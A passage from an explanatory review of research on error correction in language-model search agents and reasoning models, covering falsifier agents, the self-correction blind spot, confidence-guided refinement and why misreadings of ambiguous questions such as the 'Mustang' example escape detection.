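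In one case, the searcher had to identify an Indian sportsperson and settled on Joseph G Abraham, who fitted the clues about an award and a gold medal. The falsifier ruled him out because he was born after Indian independence and won his medal in Guangzhou, which is not a capital city. It then suggested searching for gold medallists born before independence, and the searcher found the right answer, Tulsidas Balaram. In the snooker run described earlier, the agent's candidate also failed to meet some clues, and a falsifier might have rejected it in the same way.

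Counterevidence is much more useful to a model that has learned how to respond to it. Adding falsifiers to an untrained 4-billion-parameter model raised its average score by 3.7 points, but more than half of this gain came from WideSearch, a test of collecting many facts, which has less to do with rejecting a wrong candidate. Accuracy rose from 32.7% to 39.0% on BrowseComp, whose questions combine many clues, and fell from 65.0% to 62.1% on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks. Training the model to use the falsifiers' reports then raised accuracy to 56.0% on BrowseComp and 72.8% on GAIA.

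### How well models correct themselves

In early experiments, models that rechecked their reasoning without outside feedback often failed to improve and sometimes got worse, according to the survey *AI Awareness* (2025). Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 later learned to correct some of their errors without being told to.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often correct a mistake when it appears in a user's message but miss the same mistake in their own output, which the paper calls the self-correction blind spot. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average.

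Such a large effect from one word suggests that the models could already find the errors but did not start checking for them. Most of the conversations used to tune ordinary models contain no such phrases, so the models rarely learn to write them. Reasoning models write them often, which may help explain why the largest model in Liao and colleagues' benchmark did no worse when it started from a flawed first step.

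A model's confidence can also indicate when to reconsider a solution, though not early in the reasoning. In *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement* (Jin, Tanno and colleagues, 2026), two reasoning models were at first slightly more confident in mathematics solutions that turned out wrong than in those that turned out right, though the difference was negligible for one model. In the last third of the reasoning, confidence was clearly higher for the correct solutions.

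Jin, Tanno and colleagues trained a small controller to use this pattern to decide whether to accept the answer, recheck it or try a different method. When the controller confidently accepted an answer, the answer was correct 92.6% of the time. The method relies on confidence being lower when the reasoning has gone wrong, but confidence may not be lower on the Ford branch.

### Why a misreading is harder to notice

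The Ford branch leads to a sensible answer, so the model does not meet the kind of contradiction that a slip in calculation often produces. Rechecking the steps does not help either, because a model that looks up Ford's best-selling pickup a second time gets the F-Series again. Writing "Wait" could make the model check every statement in the chain and still find nothing false.

Systems that react to failed searches have the same difficulty. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, use the question "Who wrote the book that the movie Lincoln was based on?" A model may search for Abraham Lincoln instead of the film and name the author of a biography. STRIDE rewrites a query only after a search finds no useful facts. A search for books about Abraham Lincoln would find plenty, so STRIDE would not rewrite the query.

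STRIDE is meant to prevent the error by planning before it uses any names. Its plan for this question goes from a film to its source book and then to the author, so "Lincoln" must be a film. This works because the question contains the word "movie". A similar plan for the Mustang question would go from a product to its maker and then to the maker's best-selling pickup, which fits both Ford and Fender.

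To find a misreading, a model has to question the assumption behind its steps as well as the steps themselves. FALCA comes close to this by instructing the searcher to list any unstated assumptions and "actively search against these assumptions". In the Mustang question, the unstated assumption is that the Mustang is a car, and a search for other products with that name would find Fender's guitar. Dou and colleagues did not test this instruction separately, and none of their benchmarks focuses on questions with several valid readings.
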